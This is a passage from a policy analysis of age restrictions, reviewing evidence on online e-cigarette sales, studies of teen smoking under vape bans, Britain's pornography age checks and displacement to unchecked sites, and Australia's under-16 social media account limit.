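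Officials have instead gone back to pressing the companies that sellers depend on. Pearson and colleagues found that half of the shops in their sample used Shopify, and that 26 of those 29 shops appeared to break a rule. In November 2025, 25 attorneys general and New York City wrote to Shopify asking it to cut off illegal e-cigarette sellers, and by June 2026 it had banned all vaping products (California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bonta Welcomes Shopify Ban on All E-Cigarette Sales*, 2026). The officials acknowledged in their letter that sellers might move to other providers, and the states intend to ask those providers for the same ban. The cigarette sellers also switched providers after 2005, but sales to minors still fell a long way.

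### How many minors order online

A very weak age gate can do little harm if few minors buy from the sites that use it. In the 2021 National Youth Tobacco Survey, 2.9 per cent of young vapers had bought e-cigarettes online, according to Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *Where Do Youth Get Their E-Cigarettes?* (2026). In a different survey from late 2025, 39.3 per cent of vapers aged 13 to 17 had got them from a friend and 34 per cent had asked someone else to buy them. Unlike asking a friend, ordering online usually requires a payment card and an address where no parent will open the parcel.

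Estimates of online buying vary, though. Leas cites a pandemic-era survey in which nearly 40 per cent of young vapers had bought refillable or pod-based devices online. The survey included young adults and took place when many shops had closed.

Customers may also turn to the internet when the rules for shops get tighter. After California banned most flavoured tobacco in December 2022, Google searches about buying cigarettes online were 194 per cent higher than expected, and searches for vapes were 162 per cent higher. TRDRP reports no such change in Oregon, Arizona or Nevada. The comparison with these neighbouring states makes it likely that the ban caused the rise, but searches don't necessarily lead to purchases, and most of the people searching were presumably adults.

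### Whether e-cigarette age limits raised smoking

States began to ban e-cigarette sales to minors in 2010. By 2015 many had done so, and in 2016 a federal rule extended the ban to the rest. Cigarettes already had an age limit everywhere, so the new laws made e-cigarettes harder for teenagers to get relative to cigarettes, and did so earlier in some states than in others.

Economists used this to compare states year by year, with a method called difference-in-differences. They calculated how much teenage smoking changed in states that adopted a limit and subtracted the change over the same years in states that had not. This should remove the effects of national factors, such as a media campaign, and of fixed differences between states, such as a long tradition of tobacco farming. The remaining difference is the law's effect, provided that teenage smoking would otherwise have changed by the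 same amount in both groups.

Friedman (2015), in *How does electronic cigarette access affect adolescent smoking?*, applied the method to 12- to 17-year-olds in a national household survey from 2002 to 2013. Recent smoking rose by 0.9 percentage points in states with a ban, relative to states without one. Before the first bans, smoking among teenagers had been falling by about 1.3 points every two years, according to *Youth e-cigarette bans increase youth cigarette smoking* by the R Street Institute, an American think tank. An increase of 0.9 points would cancel about 70 per cent of that fall, so smoking in the states with bans continued to decline, but more slowly.

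Pesko, Hughes and Faisal (2016) found an increase in teenage smoking of about 0.8 percentage points in the Youth Risk Behavior Survey. Dave, Feng and Pesko (2019) found an increase of about one point in later data from the same survey, and attributed roughly half of it to teenagers who had not smoked before. Pesko and Currie (2019) used birth records instead of a school survey and found more smoking among pregnant minors in rural areas.

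Abouk and Adams (2017), in *Bans on electronic cigarette sales to minors and smoking*, found the opposite, that the bans reduced smoking, using Monitoring the Future data on pupils in their final year of high school. *Ban on electronic cigarette sales to minors and youth smoking*, apparently an early version of the paper, put the reduction at 1.7 percentage points.

### Why the answers differ

The studies covered teenagers of different ages, but age alone is unlikely to explain a gap of more than two points. Pesko's teams surveyed high school pupils of all ages, including the oldest. Age could still explain part of the gap. Friedman's sample started at 12, whereas Abouk and Adams looked only at pupils aged about 17, many of whom had classmates old enough to buy. A 17-year-old might respond to a ban by waiting a few months or asking a friend, and a 14-year-old by smoking a parent's cigarettes,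 so both results could be correct for their own age groups.

The Youth Risk Behavior Survey takes place every other year, which makes it hard to see whether smoking changed just when a ban began. Monitoring the Future interviews pupils throughout the spring and records their age in months, so Abouk and Adams could tell exactly who was under the age limit. But its sample is designed to represent the country, not each state, so a state's figure can come from a handful of schools. If different schools take part before and after a ban, smoking can appear to change when it has not.

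How the studies handle trends matters most. The early version of Abouk and Adams's paper allowed each state to have its own trend in smoking. This makes sense if smoking was already following a different trend in the states that adopted bans early, but with only a year or two of data after a ban, the estimated trend can hide part of the ban's effect or exaggerate it. Friedman reported that the 0.9-point result held up under several alternative specifications and in placebo tests, in which researchers look for an effect where there shouldn't be one.

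A ban can push teenagers towards cigarettes only if it keeps e-cigarettes from them, and none of the early studies could properly measure whether bans did so. The household survey and the Youth Risk Behavior Survey had no questions about vaping in the years that Friedman and Pesko's first team studied, and Monitoring the Future included one only from 2014. Abouk and Adams found some evidence that vaping fell. In a summary, ASHEcon, the American society of health economists, treated the results as evidence of substitution "assuming that such bans did reduce teens' access". The North Carolina test gives reason to doubt that assumption, since teenagers in a state with a ban could still order e-cigarettes from three-quarters of the websites.

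The number of vapers is another reason to doubt the size of the effect. The share of American high school pupils who had vaped in the past month was 1.5 per cent in 2011 and 4.5 per cent in 2013. An extra 0.9 smokers per 100 teenagers equals a fifth of all the vapers in 2013 and more than half of them in 2011. A leaky ban would have had to turn a large share of would-be vapers into smokers to have this effect. This is possible if many of the early vapers were smokers trying to cut down. The estimate could also arise if smoking was already falling more slowly in the states that passed bans. The 1.7-point fall in Abouk and Adams's early version is even harder to explain by a change in vaping.

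Later research mostly supports substitution, though not these particular numbers. Abouk, Courtemanche and colleagues (2023) studied state and county taxes on e-cigarettes, using both Monitoring the Future and the Youth Risk Behavior Survey. They found that higher taxes reduced teenage vaping and increased smoking, including in a survey that had earlier given evidence against substitution. A tax differs from an age limit, but both make e-cigarettes harder to get without changing policy on cigarettes.

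By contrast, smoking and vaping fell together under the laws that raised the age to 21 (Section 3). This is probably because those laws covered both products, so cigarettes were no easier for teenagers to buy than vapes. E-cigarette age limits probably slowed the decline in teenage smoking in the early 2010s, though the effect could well be smaller than 0.9 points.

Whether a slower decline in smoking made the limits harmful depends on how much vaping they prevented. Suppose a limit had stopped all vaping among high school pupils in 2013, when 4.5 per cent vaped, and added 0.9 smokers per 100 pupils. Total harm would have fallen only if smoking were less than five times as harmful as vaping. By 2019, 27.5 per cent vaped, and a limit that stopped only a third of them could have prevented about nine vapers per 100. With the same 0.9 extra smokers, total harm would then have fallen if smoking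 were less than about ten times as harmful. Results from a product's first years may therefore not hold once it is popular.

### Telling displacement from a trend

A rise in the use of a substitute after an age limit doesn't by itself show displacement, because the rise may have begun earlier or have another cause. Displacement can also happen while use of the substitute is falling. Smoking fell in the states with e-cigarette bans, and someone who looked only at those states would have wrongly concluded that nobody had switched to cigarettes.

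A study needs figures for several years before the limit, both from places that adopted it and from places that did not. If the two groups were already diverging, comparing them after the change is unreliable. Having many places that adopted limits in different years helps, because a single other event is unlikely to have coincided with every law. But the usual statistical model then uses early adopters as a comparison for later ones, which distorts the result if the effect grows over time. Researchers can avoid this by comparing each new group of adopters only with places that have no limit yet.

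A second check uses people the law does not cover. The invented numbers below describe two states, one of which adopts a minimum age of 18 for buying e-cigarettes.

| Share who smoke (invented numbers) | Before | After | Change, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minors, state with the limit | 10.0% | 9.6% | −0.4 |
| Minors, state without it | 10.0% | 8.7% | −1.3 |
| Ages 18–20, state with the limit | 25.0% | 24.6% | −0.4 |
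| Ages 18–20, state without it | 25.0% | 23.7% | −1.3 |

The best estimate of displacement is 0.9 − 0.9 = 0. The first two rows give a difference of 0.9 points, but the decline in smoking slowed by the same amount among people aged 18 to 20, who could still buy e-cigarettes. Something else in the first state probably affected everyone. If smoking among the older group had fallen equally in both states, the 0.9 points would be much stronger evidence of displacement. The older group is not a perfect control, because some of its members buy for minors, but both groups are exposed to the same shops, taxes and fashions.

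The study must also measure vaping, because if vaping did not fall, a limit on it is unlikely to have caused a rise in smoking. Ideally, researchers would follow the same teenagers over time to see whether those who stopped vaping, or would otherwise have started, are the ones who smoke. Repeated surveys of different pupils can show only that vaping fell while smoking rose.

Finally, the study should record how much people smoke and vape, because a measure of past-month smoking counts someone who tried one cigarette the same as someone who smokes a pack a day. A limit that adds mostly occasional smokers does much less harm than the past-month rate suggests, and one that keeps daily smokers from switching to vapes does much more.

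## Online pornography: checked sites lose visitors and unchecked sites gain them

A teenager who meets an age check on a pornography site may find the same material on another site within seconds, whereas one who can't buy e-cigarettes may turn to a different product, such as cigarettes. Britain and more than half of the American states now require age checks on pornography sites, and researchers have begun to measure where the visitors go. Most of their data cover adults and minors together, so they are better evidence of movement between sites than of what minors do.

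### Two kinds of law

In January 2023, Louisiana became the first American state to enforce an age verification law for pornography sites. By November 2026, 27 states had such laws, according to State of Surveillance's privacy guide *Age Verification and Pornography Laws by State (2026)* (2026). Most of the laws apply only when a substantial part of a site's content, typically a third or more, is pornographic, as Tech Policy Press' *When Age Assurance Laws Meet Chatbots* (2025) explains. A large social network can therefore carry a lot of pornography without checking anyone's age.

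For decades, American courts treated compulsory age checks online as a breach of the First Amendment, which protects free speech. The Supreme Court changed course in June 2025 in *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton*, in which the adult industry's trade association challenged a Texas law that makes adults prove their age before they see material they have a right to see. Six justices held that the law burdened adults only incidentally, because its purpose was to keep the material from minors, who have no right to it. They therefore applied an intermediate test and upheld the law, pointing out that states already demand proof of age for alcohol and tobacco. The three dissenters wanted the strictest test, under which a state must show that no less restrictive measure would work as well.

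Britain's Online Safety Act requires any service that allows pornography, whatever percentage of its content that makes up, to use "highly effective" age assurance to keep children from seeing it. The duty took effect in January 2025 for sites that publish their own pornography and on 25 July 2025 for sites where users upload it. Ofcom enforces the duty and can fine companies that don't comply.

### How many sites check

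Ofcom counted 69 million completed age checks in the second half of 2025, 23 times the number in the previous six months. The checks took place at 19 pornography services, nine social media services and four dating services. On average, the services classed 57.8 per cent of the people who completed a check as adults, or as older than the challenge age. The other 42 per cent include adults who looked too young to a face scanner and had to prove their age another way, so that figure does not show how many minors were turned away.

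By June 2026, 64 of the 100 most popular pornography sites in Britain had age checks, up from 41 in August 2025. Another ten blocked British users, and the remaining 26 showed pornography to anyone. All of the top ten had checks. The number with checks had declined steadily since January 2026, because unchecked sites became popular enough to displace checked ones from the top 100.

Ofcom also estimates that Britons visit around 20,000 adult sites, and the top 100 receive only a little over a fifth of the visitors. Smaller sites are much less likely to check visitors' ages. When Ofcom sorted 226 sites by their traffic before July 2025, it found age checks on about 90 per cent of the busier sites and on a quarter or fewer of the quieter ones.

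The price of checks probably isn't the main reason. The services that gave Ofcom figures paid a median of about 6p per check, and most that reported set-up costs put them in the tens of thousands of pounds. That may be a lot for a small free site, but losing visitors can cost it far more.

### Where the visitors went

Ofcom compared traffic at 58 pornography sites before and after July 2025, using estimates from the analytics company Similarweb. Traffic fell sharply at sites that introduced checks that month. At the 17 sites that never introduced checks, traffic was broadly stable overall, but ten of them gained visitors. Their gains ranged from about 8 to 365 per cent, and the largest percentage gains were at sites that started with very little traffic. One site grew from nearly 10,000 visitors a day to around 25,000.

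These figures may understate the gains because Ofcom left out sites that added checks later. Its enforcement staff concentrate on unchecked sites that are growing, so a site that grew quickly, came under investigation and then added checks would have dropped out of the comparison.

Even so, movement between sites cannot explain all of the checked sites' losses, because estimated daily visitors across roughly 21,000 adult sites fell by about a third. Some of the missing visitors were probably using a VPN (virtual private network), which makes a device appear to be in another country. Similarweb misses people who connect to a VPN before they start browsing. Others watched less pornography. In a survey by the Lucy Faithfull Foundation, a child protection charity, 47 per cent of adults said they had cut down since the checks began.

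Traffic figures cannot show how much of the fall came from minors, because traffic also falls when a check puts off adults who don't want to send a stranger a photograph. Many adults object to these checks. Among people who still watched online pornography but had chosen not to prove their age, 96 per cent told Ofcom they had at least one concern about personal data.

Researchers in the United States had already found visitors moving to unchecked sites. In *Do Age-Verification Bills Change Search Behavior?*, Lang, Listyg and colleagues (2023) used synthetic control, which compares a state that passes a law with a mix of states without one, weighted to match the first state's past. They registered their plan in advance and ran the analysis under many different assumptions, which makes it harder to select a convenient result. An academic association that described the study to Ofcom said the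 laws may have reduced searches for compliant sites but had "inadvertently strengthened the market position of non-compliant firms".

Two newer studies, *Are you 18?* by Agarwal, Ananthakrishnan and colleagues (2026) and *Can Online Activity Be Regulated?* by Brown, Davis and Pope (2026), used records of visits, which measure use more directly than searches do. Ofcom reports that both found users moving from sites with checks to sites without them. Searches, visits and British traffic all show this shift, so it is hard to doubt that it happens.

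Whether displacement increases harm is much less certain. The association that wrote to Ofcom warned that people may end up on sites with pirated or illegal content, and Tech Policy Press says some minors may find more extreme material than they would have before. Traffic counts don't measure what the sites contain or how it affects the minors who see it.

### A panel of 701 children

Ofcom's *Children’s Passive Online Measurement* (2026) gives better evidence on minors because it recorded what they did instead of asking them. Software on the phones, tablets and computers of 701 children aged 8 to 14 logged the sites they opened for at least a second. Ofcom tracked each child for 28 days between October 2025 and March 2026.

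Fifty-four of the children, or 8 per cent, opened a pornography site. With a sample this size, the true share could easily be anywhere from 6 to 10 per cent. In the sample, 5 per cent of 8- and 9-year-olds and 13 per cent of 13- and 14-year-olds opened one.

In an earlier round, before the July 2025 deadline, Ofcom tracked 692 children and also found that about 8 per cent visited pornography sites in a month, according to the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Age Verification for Online Platforms* (2026). This doesn't mean the checks had no effect, because Ofcom changed how it recruited children and screened their data between the rounds, and says the results are not comparable. A child who opens a site and sees only the age check also counts as a visitor, so this measure might not fall even if every check worked.

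The children opened 257 different sites. The table adds up Ofcom's figures for them.

| Type of site | Sites opened | Visits | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had an age check | 118 (46%) | 2,817 | 20 h 25 min |
| Had no check | 121 (47%) | 1,137 | 6 h 29 min |
| Blocked British users | 18 (7%) | 108 | Not given |

Ofcom left out of these totals one child who made 1,441 visits to seven drawn or animated pornography sites without age checks. This child accounted for more than half of the panel's time on pornography sites. Leaving out such an unusual child makes sense when describing typical behaviour, but it also removes the worst failure from the results. With the child included, unchecked sites received 47 per cent of visits instead of 28 per cent, and more than half of the time.

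About 65 per cent of visits lasted less than ten seconds and 87 per cent less than 30. Ofcom takes this as a sign that many children were moving between sites in search of one that would let them in, which may be true, but short visits don't show that a check stopped anyone. At the two unchecked sites with the most child visitors, 58 and 75 per cent of visits lasted less than ten seconds, compared with 41 per cent at Pornhub and 38 per cent at XVideos, which both had checks. Pop-up advertisements may explain some of the shortest visits, since a window that opens by accident counts as a visit after one second.

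The sites that the children opened had a violation rate, in Section 2's terms, of 47 per cent. A child who tried five of them at random, the average number that each visiting child opened, would have a 96 per cent chance of finding at least one without a check. But only about half of the visiting children reached an unchecked site. Some had probably arrived by accident or given up, and 38 per cent opened only one site. Still, a child who keeps looking will almost certainly find an unchecked site, and each attempt takes seconds, whereas a teenager looking for cigarettes has to walk to another shop.

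### Five children before and after

Five children visited pornography sites in both rounds of tracking. They made 122 visits to Pornhub in the first round, before it had age checks, and eight in the second, when only one child visited more than once. Repeat visits are a better measure of access than short visits, because a child who finds only an age check has little reason to come back.

The sample is only five children, though, and has no comparison group. Ofcom does not break down the 122 visits by child, so one child may have made most of them. The sample also excludes children who stopped visiting pornography sites after the checks began, so it probably overstates how common displacement was.

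Four of the five visited more sites in the second round than in the first. One of them, a 14-year-old boy, spent 26 minutes on Pornhub in the first round and visited no other pornography site. In the second round he spent an hour on 25 sites, including 25 minutes on one site without an age check. Pornhub's check may well have kept him off Pornhub, but it did not reduce the time he spent on pornography sites.

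Ofcom concludes that checks work at individual sites when companies set them up properly, but do not yet work across the sector. The conclusion about the sector is well supported, because both the panel and the traffic data show visits to unchecked sites. For children, the evidence that checks work at individual sites depends heavily on five people. Even Pornhub's record is ambiguous, because 15 per cent of visits to it across the whole panel lasted more than two minutes, the highest share at any of the eight sites that the most children visited. Some children may have got in, or they may have left the page open or stayed longer because of the non-pornographic content that Pornhub added to its landing page in February 2026.

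The panel leaves out 15- to 17-year-olds, who are closer to the age limit and harder for a face scan to tell from adults. Data from dating apps give some reason for concern about this group. In May 2025, 12 per cent of those who used the internet visited at least one of the three most popular dating apps, and the share was the same in December, after the apps had introduced checks. The samples were small (193 and 118 people), but the apps were mostly using face scans without a challenge age, which they have since begun to add.

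### Where the check appears

Pornography sites can check a visitor's age on entry or later, which affects how much a child sees before being refused. Ofcom distinguishes four positions for the check, and the averages in the last column below come from its totals.

| Type of gate | What visitors see before the check | Visits | Total time | Average visit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Front gate | A page without any content | 1,058 | 5 h 39 min | 19 seconds |
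| Blur gate | Blurred images, sometimes with explicit titles | 502 | 2 h 10 min | 16 seconds |
| Image gate | Clear images, often of clothed people in sexual poses | 1,146 | 11 h 41 min | 37 seconds |
| In-video gate | The opening of a video, usually up to the first nudity | 111 | 55 min | 30 seconds |

Ofcom recommends checking visitors' ages before they enter a site. Under Ofcom's *Age checks*, a site may put the check later only if visitors can't see anything harmful before they reach it. The site must then correctly judge which of its images count as pornography, which it doesn't need to do if it checks everyone on entry.

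Visits to sites with image gates lasted about twice as long as visits to sites with front gates, probably because children were browsing and expecting to get in. But the comparison depends on a few popular sites. XVideos alone accounted for 714 of the 1,146 visits to sites with image gates and more than half of the time spent on them. Visits to sites with blur gates were even shorter than visits to sites with front gates, perhaps because one large site with a blur gate often opens as a pop-up advertisement. The panel therefore supports placing the check before any clear images, but it can't show whether a blank page works better than a blurred one.

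Ofcom published its concerns about in-video gates in January 2026. By April, none of the 19 pornography services it was studying in detail used one, and Ofcom thinks its warning may be the reason. Moving a check costs a site less than introducing one, so a regulator may be able to get a site to move one without a fine.

### How children find unchecked sites

Search engines accounted for about 30 per cent of the children's routes into pornography sites, and 62 per cent of the children who visited one came straight from a search engine at least once. Ofcom treats this as a sign that they were looking for pornography. Of the searches related to pornography or age checks, 88 per cent were on Google.

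Ofcom then ran such searches itself without logging in. In May 2026, a third of the results on Google's first page for general pornography terms led to sites that neither checked ages nor blocked British users, and 90 per cent of the searches returned at least one such site. A separate test of Bing in June found that 54 per cent of results led to unprotected sites. The methods differed, so the two figures can't be used to judge which search engine is worse. For searches about getting round age checks, 15 per cent of Google's results and 39 per cent of Bing's led to unprotected sites.

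These tests are the closest equivalent to a teenager asking friends which shop sells to minors. British law requires search engines to minimise children's exposure to pornography but does not require them to check ages. Google and Bing apply stricter settings to users they infer to be children, which does not help if a child is logged out. Both have agreed to work with Ofcom to make unprotected sites harder to find.

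Removing these sites from search results could have a large effect, because there are thousands of sites but only a few search engines. Payment rules disrupted online cigarette sales in a similar way (Section 5). But the effect would be limited, because children in the panel already knew of at least one unchecked site and searched for it by name. Children also come across pornography on social media, and the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy says that children now most often encounter harmful content on such general-purpose services.

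Some policymakers would rather check age on the device. Apple introduced age checks for iPhones and iPads in Britain in March 2026, too late for the panel to measure their effect. Of the children in the panel who visited pornography sites, 88 per cent had used a phone to do so.

### VPNs and help from adults

VPN use rose sharply when the British checks began on 25 July 2025. Similarweb estimates that VPN apps in Britain had 1.2 million daily users before that date and 2.2 million by spring 2026. The figures don't include users' ages or their reasons, and many people use VPNs for privacy.

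In a March 2026 Ofcom survey of 2,167 children aged 11 to 17, a quarter had used a VPN in the past six months, but only 5 per cent said they had used one to reach content or features meant for older people. In a separate survey, 16 per cent of 13- to 17-year-olds said they knew how to get round strong age checks, and 5 per cent said they had done so in the past year.

Ofcom warns that both 5 per cent figures may be too low, because children may not answer researchers candidly. The tracking study could not correct for this. Turning on a personal VPN on an iPhone switched off the tracking software, so the panel probably missed some of the most relevant visits, those made through a VPN.

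Five per cent is also a share of all the children surveyed, including those who never tried to reach anything restricted. If a quarter of them had wanted something behind a check, one in five of that quarter would have used a VPN to get it. The surveys do not show how many children wanted restricted material, so they can't be used to calculate the share of determined minors who succeed, which is the circumvention rate that matters most.

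The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy found no evidence that children's VPN use had grown as adults' had, but the available surveys would probably miss a moderate increase. In October 2025, 4 per cent of British parents told Ofcom that their child had started using a VPN in the previous three months, and 3 per cent said their child was using one more often. Parents may not know about their child's VPN use, and Ofcom did not ask them why the child was using one.

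Help from someone older is even harder to measure. Ofcom doesn't report how often parents or older siblings complete a check for a child, lend a document or card, or share an account that has already passed. This help resembles social sourcing of tobacco, but it probably matters less for pornography, because a child can open an unchecked site instead of asking for an embarrassing favour.

### What enforcement changed

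By July 2026, Ofcom had opened 23 investigations into the providers of 88 adult services, and 73 per cent of those services had then introduced checks or blocked British users. It had also fined seven providers a total of about £4.4 million, with individual fines from £50,000 to £1.35 million.

The 73 per cent includes both sites that put in checks and sites that blocked the whole country. A site that blocks the country keeps out adults as well as children, and may still be open to anyone with a VPN. There is no comparison group, so it is impossible to tell how many of the sites would have complied without an investigation. Still, a site that puts in checks loses visitors to its competitors, so there is little reason to expect many small sites to add them voluntarily.

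The larger difficulty is scale, because the 88 services are less than half of 1 per cent of the roughly 20,000 that Ofcom believes Britons visit. Ofcom gives priority to unchecked sites that are gaining users, which makes sense because visitors concentrate on popular sites. But visitors can move to another site before Ofcom finishes an investigation. When setting a fine, Ofcom also considers how much the company earned by not complying, which should reduce the incentive to delay.

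In a typical case reported in September, Ofcom (2026) fined a provider £700,000 for having no effective age checks between July and November 2025, and another £30,000 for not answering a request for information. By then, the site had introduced checks and later blocked British users. Ofcom issued provisional decisions against two more providers on the same day.

Ofcom (2026) announced on 23 September that it was investigating Aylo, Pornhub's owner, over its duty to keep children from pornography. CNA's *UK media regulator investigates Pornhub over age checks* (2026) also reported the investigation. The investigation does not establish that Aylo broke the law, but if Ofcom finds that the checks were weak, the fall from 122 visits to eight will need another explanation.

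Indiana sued Aylo, alleging that it had failed to keep out users who hid their location with VPNs and similar tools. A judge dismissed the case on 18 November 2026, according to *Aylo Defeats Indiana Lawsuit Over VPN Use to Bypass Age Verification* (2026) in XBIZ, an adult industry publication. This was a trial court decision, so courts in other states need not follow it.

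## Australia's minimum age for social media accounts: a rule that platforms barely applied

Ofcom has to police thousands of pornography sites, many of them small. Australia's age limit for social media covers far fewer services, most of them run by large companies. Since 10 December 2025, these services have had to keep children under 16 from holding accounts. Three months later, about seven in ten children who had an account before the law still had one, most commonly because the platform had never asked them to confirm their age.

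### What the law requires

The law requires certain social media platforms to take "reasonable steps" to prevent under-16s from having accounts. As Fraser and Griffiths explain in *Bills Digest No. 39, 2024-25*, a briefing for members of parliament, the bill did not specify which kinds of age assurance platforms could use. It left guidelines to the eSafety Commissioner, Australia's online safety regulator.

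In the regulator's view, the law covered ten platforms: Facebook, Instagram, Kick, Reddit, Snapchat, Threads, TikTok, Twitch, X and YouTube. The regulator cannot formally declare that a service is covered, so each company must judge for itself, and a court settles any disagreement between them. Under the guidelines, platforms should not rely on self-declared age alone. If a platform has reason to suspect that a user who passed one check is under 16, it should require a more robust one, such as a check against a bank record or identity document.

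The limit applies only to accounts, so a 12-year-old may lawfully watch YouTube without logging in. Children and parents face no penalty, whereas most American states used to punish minors for buying or possessing tobacco.

Platforms at first faced fines of up to A$49.5 million. In June 2026 the government announced that it would double the maximum (Albanese and Wells, *Stronger powers and double the penalties for world-leading social media law*). The House of Representatives passed the bill on 1 July (Digital Policy Alert, 2026), and a Senate committee backed it in August (So, 2026, *Senate committee backs bill boosting eSafety commissioner authority*). By November, Reuters gave the maximum as A$99 million (*Australia social media teen ban a 'modest' step*, 2026). Other reports from the same weeks give the old figure of A$49.5 million, or A$109.2 million, which may include an adjustment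 for inflation.

### Accounts and use after three months

The regulator is evaluating the law over two years with Stanford University's Social Media Lab. *Early days, early insights* (eSafety Commissioner, 2026) reports the first results. The researchers surveyed 4,121 children aged 10 to 16 and one parent of each in November and December 2025, before the law took effect, and surveyed 1,021 of these families again in March and April 2026. The results cover the 803 children who were still under 16.

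| Share of children aged 10–15, past four weeks | Had own account, before | Had own account, after | Used the platform, before | Used the platform, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube | 33.2% | 23.3% | 78.0% | 73.6% |
| Snapchat | 28.6% | 23.3% | 31.5% | 27.9% |
| TikTok | 28.2% | 21.7% | 35.8% | 34.6% |
| Instagram | 21.6% | 19.3% | 26.4% | 25.5% |
| Facebook | 12.4% | 11.2% | 17.3% | 17.2% |
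| Any of the ten platforms | 52.4% | 42.1% | 85.9% | 81.5% |

The share of children with an account fell by 10.3 percentage points, and the share who used any of the platforms fell by 4.4 points. Both changes are statistically significant, but the individual changes for Instagram and Facebook are not. Children said they used social media as often as before, and about three in five said they used it at least daily.

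The difference between accounts and use comes from children who lost their accounts but kept using the platforms. About 13 per cent of all the children had an account before the law and none afterwards. Most of them (10 per cent of all the children) still used at least one of the platforms, logged out or through someone else's account, and the other 3 per cent had stopped. Another 5 per cent had an account afterwards but not before.

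The survey followed the same children, so a change in the sample can't explain the results. But the law took effect across the whole country at once, which leaves no comparison group. The children were also about four months older in the second survey, and older children are more likely to have accounts. Without the law, the share with accounts would probably have risen a little, so the law's effect may be slightly larger than the measured fall.

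A survey of parents suggested a much larger effect. In January and February 2026, the eSafety Commissioner asked 898 parents of children aged 8 to 15 about their children's accounts. The parents reported that the share of children with accounts fell from 49.7 to 31.3 per cent, according to the regulator's compliance report, *Social Media Minimum Age* (2026). The two surveys covered different ages, but parents' reports are also unreliable. In the later survey, a third of the parents whose children used social media didn't know they did.

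Independent research found even less change in use. A study in the British Medical Journal followed 408 adolescents and found that more than 85 per cent of the under-16s still used restricted platforms (Pandey, 2026, *Australia's Under-16 Social Media Ban Shows Limited Early Impact*). Many used their own accounts, while others used alternative or shared ones, according to Xinhua's *Australia's social media ban for under-16s shows limited early impact*.

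### Why counting removed accounts misleads

In January 2026 the regulator announced that platforms had removed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts by mid-December. By June the total had passed 5 million, according to AdNews' *Penalties doubled for breaches of social media age ban* (2026). Australia has only about two million children aged 10 to 15, so judging by these totals, hardly any child would seem to still have an account.

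In the survey, 34.7 per cent of the children who had an account before the law said that a platform had shut one down. That is a little under a fifth of all the children, or fewer than 400,000 nationally. If the 4.7 million removed accounts had all belonged to these children, they would have lost an average of at least 12 each. Most of the removed accounts were therefore probably spares, or old accounts whose owners didn't notice the loss.

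The regulator warns against reading the total as a number of children. One child may have several accounts across platforms, and some of the accounts were inactive. Platforms were right to remove inactive accounts, because a child who lost one account could otherwise have gone back to an older one. Companies also count differently. If one login opens several services, a company may restrict access to one of them and leave the account in place.

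Even an exact count of the children who lost accounts would not show how well the gate worked, because it would leave out the children who still had one. It also would not show what children did after losing an account. Among the children who still had an account, 8.5 per cent had opened a new one after a platform closed the old one.

### Why children still had accounts

The regulator asked the 357 children who still had an account to explain why. They could give more than one reason, and the answers below combine all the platforms.

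| Reason for still having an account | Share of children |
|---|---|
| The platform had not asked them to confirm their age | 50.2% |
| The account listed their age as 16 or over | 37.1% |
| The platform's age check got their age wrong | 18.2% |
| They got past the check another way, such as with someone else's identity document | 12.0% |
| A parent helped them get past it | 10.9% |
| They opened a new account after losing one | 8.5% |
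| They used a VPN | 7.4% |
| A parent reported the account, but the platform did not remove it | 4.1% |
| They appealed and got the account back | 2.5% |

Half of these children had not met any age check. This reason was most common on YouTube, where 48.7 per cent of the children with accounts gave it, and least common on Facebook (28.2 per cent). The children may have forgotten a check, but the parents surveyed in January and February gave the same main reason.

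The second reason is circumvention in the strict sense, since the child or someone else had entered a false birth date. Some of these dates were probably entered years earlier, because most platforms already had a minimum age of 13. An 11-year-old who claimed to be 13 in 2022 would have appeared to be 16 in 2025. A platform that accepts the date without further checks is relying on self-declaration, which the guidelines don't allow.

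VPNs played a small part here, as they did in British children's answers about pornography sites. The 7.4 per cent is a share of the children who kept accounts, or about 3 per cent of all those surveyed.

Parental help was also uncommon. The 10.9 per cent equals about 39 children, or one in 20 of the whole sample. Friends and relatives supply much of the tobacco that minors use, but a child whose platform never checks their age doesn't need a helper. The regulator draws the same conclusion about workarounds in general. The current figure is therefore a poor guide to how common parental help would be if platforms checked everyone.

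In the second survey, 68.1 per cent of parents supported the age limit and 21.1 per cent opposed it, almost the same as before the law. If most of the opponents were willing to pass a check for their child, parental help could become several times as common as it is now. Some supporters might also make an exception for a child who is nearly 16.

Some platforms have made it easier for parents to help a child get around the age limit than to help enforce it. The regulator found that certain companies asked parents who reported an under-age account to prove they were the child's parents, for example with a lawyer's letter. They did not always ask for as much proof from someone who claimed to be a parent and vouched that a child was 16. On some platforms, moderators searched a reported account for signs of the user's age and, if they found none, left it open without asking the user to take an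 age check.

### Face scans near the age of 16

Many platforms let users prove their age with a face scan. Before the law took effect, the government sponsored the Age Assurance Technology Trial to test such methods. According to the eSafety Commissioner, the trial found face-based estimation effective, particularly for confirming that someone is much younger or much older than the limit. Face-based estimation is wrong more often for children close to 16, including the 14- and 15-year-olds whom the law is most likely to affect.

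The table uses a simple model to show how quickly a child's chance of a false pass rises near the age limit. The model assumes that a scanner's estimates follow a bell curve centred on the true age, with a standard deviation of 1.5 years, so that they are wrong by 1.2 years on average. These figures are invented, and real systems vary.

| Child's true age | One scan, pass mark 16 | At least one pass in five scans | One scan, challenge age 18 |
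|---|---|---|---|
| 12½ | 1% | 5% | Under 0.1% |
| 13½ | 5% | 22% | 0.1% |
| 14½ | 16% | 58% | 1% |
| 15½ | 37% | 90% | 5% |

A challenge age of 18 would stop nearly all of these children, but many people who may lawfully have an account would also have to give stronger proof of age. In the model, this would apply to 84 per cent of 16½-year-olds and 63 per cent of 17½-year-olds, and many people that age have no suitable document. Without the challenge age, the scanner would still wrongly flag 37 per cent of 16½-year-olds.

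The third column shows the effect of letting children try again. Companies that sell age checks generally recommend no more than five attempts, but the regulator found that some platforms allowed ten or more. In the model, a 14½-year-old who is scanned ten times has an 82 per cent chance of passing at least once. By this calculation, even the recommended maximum of five seems too lenient.

The column assumes that each scan's error is independent of the last, which exaggerates the benefit of trying again. A scanner that mistakes a boy's face for a 17-year-old's will probably do so every time. If the platform later suspects that he is under age and asks him to repeat the check, he will probably pass again. The regulator describes such a case, in which a father reports his 15-year-old's account, the platform orders another face scan and the child passes. A second check should use a different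 method, because repeating the first one either gives a child another chance to pass or repeats the original mistake.

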